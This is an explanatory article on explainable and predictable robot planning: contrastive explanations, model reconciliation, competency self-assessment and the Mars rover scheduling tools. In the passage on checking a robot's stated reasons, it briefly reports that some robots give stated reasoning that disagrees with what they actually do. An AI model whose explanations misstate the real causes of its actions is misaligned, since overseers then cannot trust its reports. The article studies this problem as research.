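# Explainable and predictable planning for autonomous robots, and how robots can know their own limitations

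## What it means for a robot to be predictable, explainable and aware of its limits

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions to reach a goal that people have set. Someone tells a delivery robot where to take a parcel, and the robot works out the route, the speed and what to do about a shut door. Most working robots do not make such choices. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and describes most deployed robots as single-purpose machines that repeat one job, such as spraying cars. A worker can learn the movements of such a machine in a morning. A robot that plans for itself may act differently from one day to the next, for a good reason that nobody nearby can see. Researchers have therefore tried to build robots whose behaviour people can anticipate and question, and robots that can detect when a task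 is beyond them.

### From sensing to movement

In the most common design, perception software turns camera images and range readings into an estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. A planning stage turns that estimate into a route or a list of steps. A controller then converts this plan into motor commands many times a second, correcting for slips and bumps. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on vision-guided control, describes architectures that separate perception from control in this way as dominant across robotics, from drones to self-driving cars.

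The choice of what to do matters most here. For example, a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The main corridor takes 60 seconds when it is clear and 180 seconds when it is blocked, which happens one time in five. A service route always takes 90 seconds. The robot finds out about a blockage only after it has set off, so the corridor takes an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 180 = 84 seconds. The corridor is therefore six seconds faster on average, but the service route is 90 seconds faster in the worst case. Both criteria are sensible, and the hospital has to decide which one it wants.

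A planner is a program that works out in advance a sequence of actions that should reach a goal. It needs a planning model, a description of the world that the program can search. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a standard form with five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, "drive to the ward by the corridor" requires the robot to be at the pharmacy, and afterwards the robot is at the ward and no longer at the pharmacy. A plan is valid if it leads from the starting state to a state that satisfies the goal, and optimal if no valid plan costs less. In the simplest models, the effects of an action are certain.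 The hospital robot needs a Markov decision process, a model in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities.

A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. One way to produce a policy is behaviour cloning, in which people operate the robot while the system records the images, the robot's state and the commands. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces those commands. If porters had steered the hospital robot for a month and mostly used the corridor, the policy would mostly use the corridor too. It need not contain figures such as 84 and 90 to compare. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a characteristic weakness of this method, which is that a small early error can bring the robot to a situation that the demonstrators rarely encountered, where another error is more likely. New observations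 help the robot recover, but the demonstrations may still not have covered every situation it will meet.

Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, contrasts learners with solvers, which include planners. Both compute an output from an input, but a learner derives the whole function from data beforehand, whereas a solver computes each answer from a model when it is needed. If the corridor starts to jam more often, an engineer can change one number in the planner's model, but the policy needs new demonstrations. However, someone has to supply the planner's model, and its searches can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Geffner also called learned systems opaque and inflexible. Rachman and colleagues report general-purpose AI models running robots with "astonishing ability", so the charge of inflexibility is dated. The charge of opacity has held up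 better, since Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe research into the internal workings of large robot models as still nascent.

Many robots combine planning with learning. The thesis *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) recommends planning for the high-level steps and learning for the low-level movements, but it also describes a system in which trained networks do the planning. It is therefore useful to ask which of a robot's choices come from a model that a person can inspect. By the definition in *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025), a controller that selects actions without a model also acts without a plan, so it has no plan to inspect.

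### Five properties that a robot can have separately

In everyday speech, words like "predictable" and "transparent" cover several different qualities. Published research definitions also overlapped and sometimes conflicted, which is why Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues wrote their taxonomy, *Explicability?* (2018). The definitions below separate five properties.

| Property | Meaning | What it depends on |
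|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Behaviour that an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect | The observer's expectation |
| Legible | Behaviour that lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early | The other goals the robot might have |
| Explicable | A plan close to the one the observer would expect, given what the observer believes about the robot | The observer's picture of the robot |
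| Explainable | A planner able to give the reasons for its choices in terms a person can follow and check | What the person asks and understands |
| Guaranteed safe | A proof, or a bound on probability, that the robot stays out of specified unsafe states while stated assumptions hold | The assumptions, and the list of unsafe states |

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable from legible motion and found in experiments that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, traced the conflict to the different inferences involved: predictability concerns the movement an observer expects when they know the goal, while legibility concerns the goal they infer from the movement they see. They modeled the expected movement as the one with the lowest cost,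 meaning whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimize, such as distance. A path of cost C gets a predictability score of exp(−C), so the score drops exponentially as the path becomes less efficient. For legibility, they used Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a goal given the path so far is proportional to the probability of that path given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with.

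Suppose the hospital corridor leads to both the ward and a laboratory, while the service route leads only to the ward. A nurse who knows the robot is going to the ward expects it to take the corridor, so that choice is predictable. A visitor who does not know the goal learns almost nothing from it. Suppose the visitor thinks both destinations are equally likely, and believes the robot always takes the corridor to the laboratory and takes it nine times in ten to the ward. When the robot enters the corridor, the visitor's probability that it is going to the ward falls from 50% to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%. Taking the service route would be legible, because the visitor would know at once that the robot was going to the ward, but it would surprise the nurse.

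Explicability depends on what the observer believes about the robot and its surroundings. Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan by its distance from the nearest plan that the observer expects, and they leave open whether to measure distance by cost or by the actions used. A nurse who has never seen the corridor blocked believes that it takes 60 seconds, so the service route looks 30 seconds worse to her than the obvious plan. She finds it inexplicable, even if the robot has good reasons for choosing it. This is close to what Dragan and Srinivasa call unpredictable, and the two ideas are nearly the same when a whole plan is judged in advance. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the observer can single out one plan. If the nurse thinks that the routes take equally long, either choice will seem reasonable to her, but she can't tell which one the robot will make, so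 the plan is explicable but unpredictable. If she instead expects the corridor and the robot turns into the service route, she can predict the rest of the trip exactly because there is only one way on, although the plan as a whole is still not the one she expected.

A robot is explainable if the reasons for its decisions are available. If the hospital planner has a live feed of trolley positions, it will switch routes from one trip to the next. A nurse could follow the reason for each switch afterwards, but she cannot foresee the switches without the feed. The policy trained on the porters' driving is predictable but not explainable, because it heads for the corridor nearly every time and cannot give a reason. Even an explicit model does not guarantee that decisions will be easy to explain. In *Explainable Planning*, which starts from the questions people ask planners, Fox, Long and Magazzeni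 (2017) point out that entirely trustworthy and well-understood algorithms can still produce decisions that are hard to explain.

Safety is separate from both explainability and predictability. Comparing 84 seconds with 90 justifies the route but doesn't show whether the robot will hit someone. To establish safety, engineers specify a set of physical states to avoid, such as contact with a person at speed, and prove that the robot stays out of them, provided that its sensors see far enough, its brakes work and nobody moves faster than the engineers assumed. A robot with such a proof could still be unpredictable, switching between the two routes all day, while a robot that leaves on the hour by the same corridor is predictable but dangerous if its brakes are worn. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot that never causes a hazard can still feel unsafe to someone who could not predict its response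 to a command. They also stress that the list of unsafe states leaves out a lot. For example, a robot can give medicine to the wrong patient without colliding with anything.

### The argument that connects them

If the properties are so separable, it needs an argument to show why anyone should want them together. The usual case has five steps:

1. People near a robot must be able to anticipate what it will do.
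2. Anticipation is easier if the robot's choices have reasons that somebody can state.
3. People can check stated reasons.
4. The checks hold only under assumptions.
5. So the robot must notice when the assumptions fail.

The least contested requirement is that people can anticipate what a robot will do. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, warned that robots that behave unexpectedly add to people's mental load and may put them at risk. Rachman and colleagues go further and make prediction a condition of using a robot at all. They calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. This figure measures reliability rather than predictability, since a robot can carry out its task without fault and still surprise everyone. It is still relevant to anticipation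 because nobody nearby knows which 100 movements will go wrong.

People disagree about whether knowing a robot's reasons helps them predict what it will do. A nurse who knows that the robot compares average times can work out what it will do when those times change, even in cases she has never seen. But regular habits may make a robot just as predictable, and people can anticipate motion that matches their expectations without any explanation. Reasons can also be too numerous or too technical for anyone in a busy corridor to use.

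Whether a robot's explanation can be checked depends on how the robot works. If it uses an explicit model, anyone can recompute the 84 and the 90, and count how often the corridor is blocked. A learned model may also produce a reason in fluent English, but Sinha and colleagues describe robots whose stated reasoning and executed behaviour disagree, as well as robots that do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Checking the stated reason therefore doesn't show why the robot acted as it did. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how far anyone can establish this for vision-language-action models (VLAs), the networks that turn camera images and a worded instruction directly into movement.

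People generally agree that checks depend on assumptions, but disagree about how much the checks are worth once those assumptions are stated. The hospital robot's choice, for example, depends on the one-in-five figure. If p is the chance of a blockage, the corridor takes 60 + 120p seconds on average, which passes 90 once p exceeds one in four. Building work could raise p that far in a day. The planner's arithmetic would still be correct and its stated reason easy to follow, but the reason would be false. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, argue that formal methods for judging a robot's abilities need strong assumptions about the task and the robot's design, and that the methods become less effective under uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues are more positive about physical safety, where they credit such methods with strong assurances for cars,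 drones and space robots, but much less positive about common-sense hazards, which no one can list in full.

This conclusion is disputed on two points. First, a supervisor might notice failed assumptions, so the robot may not have to. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) answer in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that supervisors and users are not experts in the robot's components, so the robot must give them the information in a form they can use. Second, the robot may not be able to notice failed assumptions, because a program that checks for them also relies on assumptions. Israelsen and colleagues concede that it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment of competence is correct.

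### Awareness of limits as five abilities

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness in artificial systems as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, with no claim about consciousness. On that definition, "the robot knows that the corridor is blocked" means that the robot holds this information and acts on it. The paper also treats awareness as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so a system can be strong in one and very weak in another. Five practical abilities make up a robot's awareness of its own limits.

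The robot needs to know what a task demands, because its competence can only be judged against a standard. Israelsen and colleagues have an outside evaluator set that standard. If the ward needs its medicine within two minutes, the corridor meets the limit on four trips in five and the service route on every trip. If the limit is three minutes, both routes always meet it. A robot that only minimizes average time will take the corridor in both cases, and will miss the two-minute limit on one trip in five.

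A robot also needs to know what it can do. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes introspection, which determines what the robot can accomplish, from self-assessment, which estimates how likely it is to accomplish a given task. A robot may be able to open doors but still be unlikely to get through a particular door while carrying a full tray.

Both kinds of knowledge become outdated, so the robot must notice when conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) lists wear and damage to the robot, uncertainty in the environment, and departures from the conditions in which engineers validated it. The paper's method compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions and triggers a new assessment when they diverge. In the hospital, if blockages rise to one in three trips, the corridor's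 average time becomes 100 seconds, and a robot that never compares its trip times with its model will keep choosing the corridor.

The robot then has to report its confidence, and the report has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence should succeed. Israelsen and Ahmed compare this to a well-tuned Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from noisy sensors that also calculates how large its error is likely to be. Calibration is a modest requirement. If a robot completes about 80% of its corridor trips within a two-minute limit, it can report 80% before every trip and be calibrated, but the ward can't tell from those reports which trips will be late.

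Finally, the robot needs a safe fallback, something it can still do when the task is beyond its abilities. The hospital robot might pull over to the wall and call a porter. Stopping where it is may not be safe, because a robot halted in the middle of a blocked corridor adds to the blockage and could hold up an emergency bed.

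## How a planner answers "why this and not that?"

When the hospital robot turns into the main corridor, a nurse may ask why. She may not know where it is going, or she may know and think that the service route would be better. These two questions need different answers, even if she uses the same words for both. Fox and colleagues list six questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer:

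1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
3. Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do you need to replan now?
6. Why don't you need to replan now?

Fox and colleagues treat a request for an explanation as an attempt to learn something the asker thinks the system knows and she does not. The nurse already knows that the robot is trying to reach the ward, so "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of every useful step in every plan, does not answer the first question. In a long plan, the asker may not know the purpose of a step. In one electricity network, for example, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because supply at the evening peak depended on it, and by evening the network would have been too heavily loaded to reconfigure. In a short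 plan, the purpose of each step is usually obvious, so "why did you do that?" tends to mean "why didn't you do what I would have done?"

The paper gives several reasons planners should be easier to explain than neural networks. A planning model describes what actions do, not how to choose between them, so someone who knows the hospital can understand the model without knowing how the search works. Most planners also make each choice by a fixed, repeatable rule, and running a plan leaves a record of observations and actions that people can examine. However, many planners choose actions using a heuristic, a rough estimate of the distance to the goal, and telling the nurse that the corridor had a lower heuristic value would not help her.

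Research on learned systems has also advanced since 2017. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, including methods that produce policies as readable rules or decision trees. Relatively few papers in that field cover counterfactual methods, which identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places "why did I do this instead of that?" at the highest of three levels of causal reasoning. To answer it, a robot has to work out what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, which takes more than noticing regularities or predicting the effects of its actions. A planner can work this out directly by planning again.

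### Trying out the alternative

A contrastive explanation compares what the robot did with the foil, the alternative the asker had in mind. In the method Fox and colleagues propose, the system follows the original plan up to the point where the person would have acted differently. It inserts the person's action there, plans again from the resulting state, and compares the two plans. In the hospital, the service route takes 90 seconds and the corridor takes 84 on average, so the robot can tell the nurse that her route would take six seconds longer on average.

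This can go wrong if the planner undoes the forced action. Suppose the model divides the service route into steps, where the first, going through the service door, takes 2 seconds and the rest take 88. Once through the door, the robot could instead go back in 2 seconds and take the corridor in 84. That total of 86 seconds is shorter than 88, so the planner turns the robot around. The resulting plan takes 88 seconds, including the first trip through the door, and uses the corridor, so the nurse still doesn't know how long her own route would take.

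One remedy is to forbid the planner from returning to the state where the person intervened. This prevents the immediate U-turn, but the planner may still find a longer way back to the original plan, such as a side passage from the service route to the corridor. Fox and colleagues suggest that the system then report the cost of both plans and let the person force further actions, with a new explanation after each one.

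Their example of two simulated rovers shows how long this dialogue can become. In the original plan, Rover0 samples a rock and Rover1 does everything else, which takes 53 units of time. A user asks why Rover1 doesn't take the sample. Without Rover0's sampling action, the best plan the planner finds takes 63 units and gives all the work to Rover1, so the user asks about that too. When the planner has to use Rover0, it sends the rover on a drive that achieves nothing. When Rover0 has to achieve a goal without sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan. Each comparison narrows down the possibilities, but none includes the underlying reason, which is that Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and only Rover1 carries the right camera.

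### Turning the question into a restriction

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, build the person's question into the planning model. The question implies a constraint φ, and adding it to the original model Π gives a restricted model, Π × φ. The same planner can solve both models, and any alternative it finds for Π × φ must also be a valid plan for Π that satisfies φ.

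For example, to require the service route, an engineer can add a fact to the model, "the robot has used the service route", which starts out false. Driving along the service route makes it true, and the goal becomes "the robot is at the ward and has used the service route". Similarly, to ask what would happen if the robot left later, the engineer gives the departure action a precondition that holds only after a certain time. The system then displays the original plan beside the new one, and the person can ask further questions, each of which adds another restriction.

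Krarup and colleagues chose which questions to support by studying what people ask. They made sure that 15 participants knew the models well, showed them videos of three planning scenarios, and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how". About 90% of the total fitted one of seven contrastive forms. In the most common form, with 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan at all. In the next, with 35, they asked why the plan used one action instead of another at a particular point. People who know less about a system may ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues cite a study in which people assessed an agent in StarCraft, a video game with much hidden information, and more than 70% of their questions were "what" questions.

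A restricted model can still produce an unhelpful comparison. In the paper's warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry take 20.003 minutes to put two pallets on their shelves. A user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4. The restricted plan includes this action and takes 23.004 minutes, but neither robot uses the shelf, so the comparison shows only how much time a pointless detour adds. Krarup and colleagues therefore added facts that trace a causal chain from the forced action to one of the goals. The new plan takes 29.003 minutes and meets this requirement only by having Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4, then pick it up again and carry it to its destination. A user might conclude that preparing shelf 4 adds nine minutes, although the planner has just found a contrived use for it. The paper presents this technique as a first step and leaves stronger versions to future work.

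Planning again also takes time, and it may fail. In tests with 840 restricted problems, generated from random questions, the planner failed to solve 86 within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the underlying problems. When it found a plan, the median delay was less than four seconds for each underlying problem. On the harder problems, many of the restrictions led to better plans than the original, so the correct answer to "why not that?" is sometimes that the person's suggestion is better.

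In a second study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to question the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Ten people, chosen at random, used a version that highlighted the costs and the differences between the two plans, while the other ten saw the same plans side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Because both groups saw the alternative plans, the difference is evidence for highlighting rather than for contrastive explanation itself. The study also measured whether people felt they understood the plan, not whether they did. Its statistical result is probably overstated, since the reported p-value of about one in ten million is too small for the reported test statistic if each person counts once. The analysis seems to have treated each person's several ratings as independent. Even with highlighting,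 some participants wanted the logic behind the robot's choices, and one wanted the explanation as a sentence.

### Which plan is better depends on the measure

The corridor is faster on average, but if the ward needs its medicine within 100 seconds, the service route always meets the deadline and the corridor meets it only 80% of the time. The robot therefore has to name a measure when it answers "why is your plan better than mine?" Fox and colleagues accept "I was using a different measure" as a valid explanation, provided the robot's plan is better on the measure it used. They propose scoring both plans on the measure the person cares about with a validator, a program that simulates and checks plans.

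However, the model must contain the information needed to calculate the new measure. If an engineer has simplified the corridor to a single time of 84 seconds, the validator will report that the corridor always meets the 100-second deadline. Scoring two existing plans also doesn't show that either is the best. A third route might be more punctual than both, and the planner would find it only by searching again with punctuality as its objective. Fox and colleagues noted in 2017 that several planners for complex problems could minimize total duration, but almost none could optimize anything else.

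The nurse may accept all the figures and still prefer her own plan, perhaps because she cares more about punctuality than the hospital does. If she believes that the corridor is closed today, the robot needs to correct that belief before a comparison of times will make sense to her.

### Why "you can't" is harder to explain

Some impossibilities are easy to explain. If the service door is locked, the robot cannot take the service route because one of that action's preconditions is false, and a validator can identify which one. It is much harder to explain why an action that is possible now would make the goal unreachable later, or why no plan works at all. A proof of impossibility has to rule out every plan, whereas one valid plan is enough to show that a task is possible. Even a building with 30 doors, each open or shut, has more than a billion combinations of door positions.

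Fox and colleagues suggest using model checking, a technique for testing whether a property holds in every state a system can reach. An engineer gives the model checker the claim that the medicine never reaches the ward. If the claim is false, the checker returns a sequence of actions that breaks it, which is a plan for delivering the medicine. If the claim holds in every reachable state, the checker has proved that no plan exists. Even a correct proof may explain very little, because it is the record of an exhaustive search. Krarup and colleagues describe research on "excuses", which are changes to the task that would make it solvable. "I could deliver the medicine if someone unlocked the service door" is more useful to the nurse than a proof, because it tells her what to do.

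These problems are worse in hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices, such as which route to take, with continuous changes, such as a battery running down. Planning for hybrid systems is in general undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, points out that when a planner fails, it is thus unclear whether there is no plan or the planner just couldn't find one. The thesis extends the method of replanning with a changed model to hybrid systems, and uses bounded reachability analysis to try to prove that no plan exists. This analysis examines which states the system can reach within a set bound, so it cannot rule out plans that go beyond it.

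Sarwar also develops two ways to explain a failure. The first finds an irreducible infeasible set, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. Suppose the hospital robot has to charge for 20 seconds before it leaves, the corridor is closed, and the medicine must arrive within 100 seconds. Charging and then taking the service route would take 110 seconds. The robot could arrive in time if it skipped charging (90 seconds) or if the corridor were open (80 seconds), and without the deadline, 110 seconds would be acceptable. The robot can therefore name these three constraints and let the staff decide which to relax. The second method identifies waypoints that every plan would have to pass through, which divides the task into smaller problems. The robot can then explain its failure by naming the stage it cannot reach.

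### Explaining a change of plan

People may also need an explanation when a robot changes its plan partway through a task. Fox and colleagues describe a method used in ROSPlan, a software framework for planning on robots. After the planner produces a plan, ROSPlan lists the facts that the plan's actions require and that are assumed not to change, such as which places are connected. Each time the robot updates its knowledge, ROSPlan checks whether any of these facts has changed. If one has, ROSPlan alerts the planner, and the explanation for replanning is the changed fact and the action that needed it.

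In one example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a structure planned to travel between waypoints 32 and 36 at time 401. At time 215, while observing something else, it detected that the two waypoints were not connected. It could therefore replan long before reaching the obstruction and give the missing connection as its reason.

This method doesn't detect every reason to change a plan, because the list covers what the plan needs to work but not what makes it better than the alternatives. If the hospital corridor jams more often, the service route may become faster on average. But the robot can still drive down the corridor, so all the facts on the list remain true and the software raises no alarm.

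The sixth question, why the robot doesn't need to replan, arises when something unexpected happens and the robot carries on. If the changed fact is not on the list, the robot can explain that its plan doesn't depend on it. For a delay, the robot compares the time lost with the time it had to spare. A robot on the service route with a 100-second deadline has 10 seconds to spare, so if it loses 6 seconds behind a trolley, it can explain that it still has 4 left. For plans with many linked deadlines, Fox and colleagues point to simple temporal networks, which represent the minimum and maximum times allowed between events. Programs can use them to check whether the robot can still meet its deadlines.

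### Explaining a Mars rover's schedule

Operators of NASA's Perseverance rover have used explanations of this kind in their daily work. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes two programs developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Copilot, which runs on Earth, schedules the rover's activities, and Crosscheck explains why an activity did not fit. Each activity has a priority, a duration and a set of constraints, such as when it may start, whether it needs the robotic arm and which activities must come first. Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. If it finds no valid time for an activity, it leaves that activity out. The operators regard every activity as mandatory, so they want to know why any was left out.

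Crosscheck first finds the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits in the schedule. It reruns the scheduler on shorter lists of activities, halving the range of possibilities each time, so an activity that is 64th in priority needs about six reruns. It then works out when each constraint could be satisfied and looks for the smallest set of constraints with no time in common, checking them individually, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) shows an activity that failed because its permitted times did not overlap with those allowed by an activity it depended on. This would happen, for instance, if the rover had to take a photograph before noon but only after a drive that ended at one o'clock. The operators could then allow a later photograph or schedule an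 earlier drive. If all the constraints can be satisfied at the same time, Crosscheck looks for other causes, such as too little energy or a heater that the rover may not use at that hour.

Crosscheck's task is easier than proving that no schedule exists. Copilot never moves an activity once it has placed it, so "no valid time" means that none remained after it placed the earlier activities. A different order might have fit everything. The explanation correctly describes what Copilot did, but it doesn't show that the request was impossible. The engineers accepted this limitation because they wanted the same algorithm to run on the rover, whose processor is more than 1,000 times slower than a desktop processor from 2016.

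Yelamanchili and colleagues report that Copilot was in daily use by March 2021, with Crosscheck as part of the ground system. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that the rover's onboard planner entered primary operations on October 5, 2023. The planner adjusts the schedule when temperatures or battery performance differ from expectations, or when activities fail or finish early or late. This can save a lot of time. Agrawal and colleagues cite data from an earlier rover mission in which activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, and they planned to use the ground tools to predict what the onboard planner would do and to reconstruct what it had done. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the onboard planner had executed more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days. The operators clearly rely on the planner, but these figures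 don't measure how much the explanations contributed to that. JPL (2025) also credits design, training and testing, and its engineers tested the onboard planner for two years before putting it in control.

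## Explaining by correcting what a person believes about the robot

The operators of a Mars rover work with the same constraints as its scheduler, so an explanation in those terms makes sense to them. A nurse doesn't know the hospital robot's planning model. Suppose she thinks the main corridor is blocked half the time. She would then expect it to take 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 180 = 120 seconds on average, and think the robot has chosen a route 30 seconds slower than the service route. If the robot tells her that the corridor takes 84 seconds, she will think it has miscalculated. She needs to know that the corridor is blocked only one time in five.

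*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as correcting what a person believes about the robot. Model reconciliation changes the model that the person uses to judge the plan, whereas contrastive explanation involves testing the person's alternative in the robot's model.

Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the person's model, and π* a plan that is optimal in M_R. C(π*, M) is the cost of the plan according to a model M, and it is infinite if the plan would fail in M. C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. An explanation is a set of changes, all consistent with M_R, that turns M_H into a new model M′ in which the robot's plan falls less far short of the best one:

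C(π*, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π*, M_H) − C*(M_H)

The explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero, meaning no other plan looks better to the person. For the nurse, the gap is 120 − 90 = 30 seconds before the correction and 84 − 84 = 0 afterwards. "One in five" changes her mind because it is below the break-even rate of one in four. The definition covers only actions whose outcomes are certain, so the model has to include the blockage rate in the average time the corridor takes. It also assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can.

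### Four sets of corrections

Suppose the nurse is also wrong about other things. She thinks that handing over the medicine takes 30 seconds, when it takes 10. She also thinks that the service door takes 22 seconds and the drive beyond it 68, when they take 2 and 88. These last two mistakes cancel out, so her total of 90 seconds for the service route is right. Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation, which would give her different corrections.

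| Type | What it contains | What the nurse hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Blockages, handover, door, drive |
| Plan patch | Differences in the actions that the plan uses | Blockages, handover |
| Minimally complete | The shortest set that makes the plan optimal for her | Blockages |
| Minimally monotonic | The shortest set that keeps the plan optimal whichever other differences she learns about | Blockages, drive |

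The plan patch is easy to compute but makes a poor selection of what to tell the nurse. It includes the handover, which takes equally long on either route, and leaves out the service route because the robot isn't using it. If the nurse had known from the start that the door takes 2 seconds, she would have estimated 70 seconds for the service route, and she would still have preferred it to the corridor after a plan patch.

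The minimally complete explanation is a single sentence and doesn't need to mention her other mistakes. But it stops working if she later sees how quickly the door opens, because she will then think the service route takes 70 seconds. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by adding that the drive takes 88 seconds. She will then think the service route takes at least 90 seconds, whatever she believes about the door.

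The shorter explanation is not always part of the longer one. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a wasted step. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if she then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouching step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The longer, minimally monotonic explanation therefore consists of two other facts, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

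### Searching for the smallest set

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program breaks each model into separate facts, such as "driving requires a tucked arm". It starts from the person's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. After each change it runs a planner, and it stops when the robot's plan is as good as any other. It can save time by first trying corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently prefer, since at least one of the missing corrections must concern those actions.

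The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and adds the person's mistakes to it. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that leaves the robot's plan optimal, whichever of them remain. The robot must correct the rest. The nurse's mistakes about the handover and the door can remain.

Ten differences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems after deleting random parts of the model to represent what the person didn't know. In the block-stacking and rover problems, which had 10 differences, the minimally complete explanations contained one to three corrections. In the delivery problems they contained four or five out of five, so little could be left out. The search slowed sharply as the number of differences grew, from 18 seconds with three to almost two hours with 10 on one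 block-stacking problem. A version whose test for optimality took less computation was sometimes faster, but on two delivery problems it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

Sarwar questions whether a plan has to be optimal before a robot can explain it. The search depends on testing whether a plan is optimal, and the program could not reliably do this for hybrid systems, where planning is in general undecidable.

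### What happened when people gave and received corrections

A 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues), reports two studies based on a search-and-rescue mission. In the mission, a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its human commander has a map from before the disaster.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 participants who were asked only to show that each plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The other 10 were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People therefore do produce minimally complete explanations, but mainly when asked to be brief. Participants were more confident that the map changes were necessary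 than that they were sufficient. Many also added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation usually answered correctly. However, the correct answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so participants could have scored well by simply trusting the robot. Better evidence is that they also tended to choose correctly on maps where a plan patch could not establish that the plan was optimal.

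Participants still asked for explanations about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a plan, since people are not perfect planners. Even so, explaining had a clear advantage over changing the plan to suit the commander, because it let the robot keep its own best plans. Those plans had an average cost of 5.5, compared with 16 for plans that matched the commander's expectations.

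The studies leave a large gap because they don't test whether a robot can work out what a person believes. The experimenters gave the participants the faulty maps, so the robot knew exactly what they believed. A robot in a hospital won't be given that information about a nurse.

### When the robot is unsure what the person believes

One solution is the "conformant" explanation Sarwar describes, which works for every model the person might have. Suppose one nurse is wrong only about the blockages, while another also thinks the service route takes 70 seconds. If the robot doesn't know which nurse it is talking to, it can give both corrections. This is safe, but the explanation gets longer as the robot becomes less certain about its listener.

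Another solution uses probabilities. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) restates the problem in logic. The robot has a conclusion that follows from its own knowledge but not from the person's, and it looks for facts that would make the conclusion follow for her too. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, extend this to a person whose beliefs the robot knows only with some probability. They score an explanation ε of a conclusion φ by its explanatory power:

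log₂[P(φ | ε) ÷ P(φ)] + γ · P(ε)

The first term measures how much the explanation would raise her confidence in the conclusion if she accepted it. The second is higher the more plausible she already finds the explanation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets its weight.

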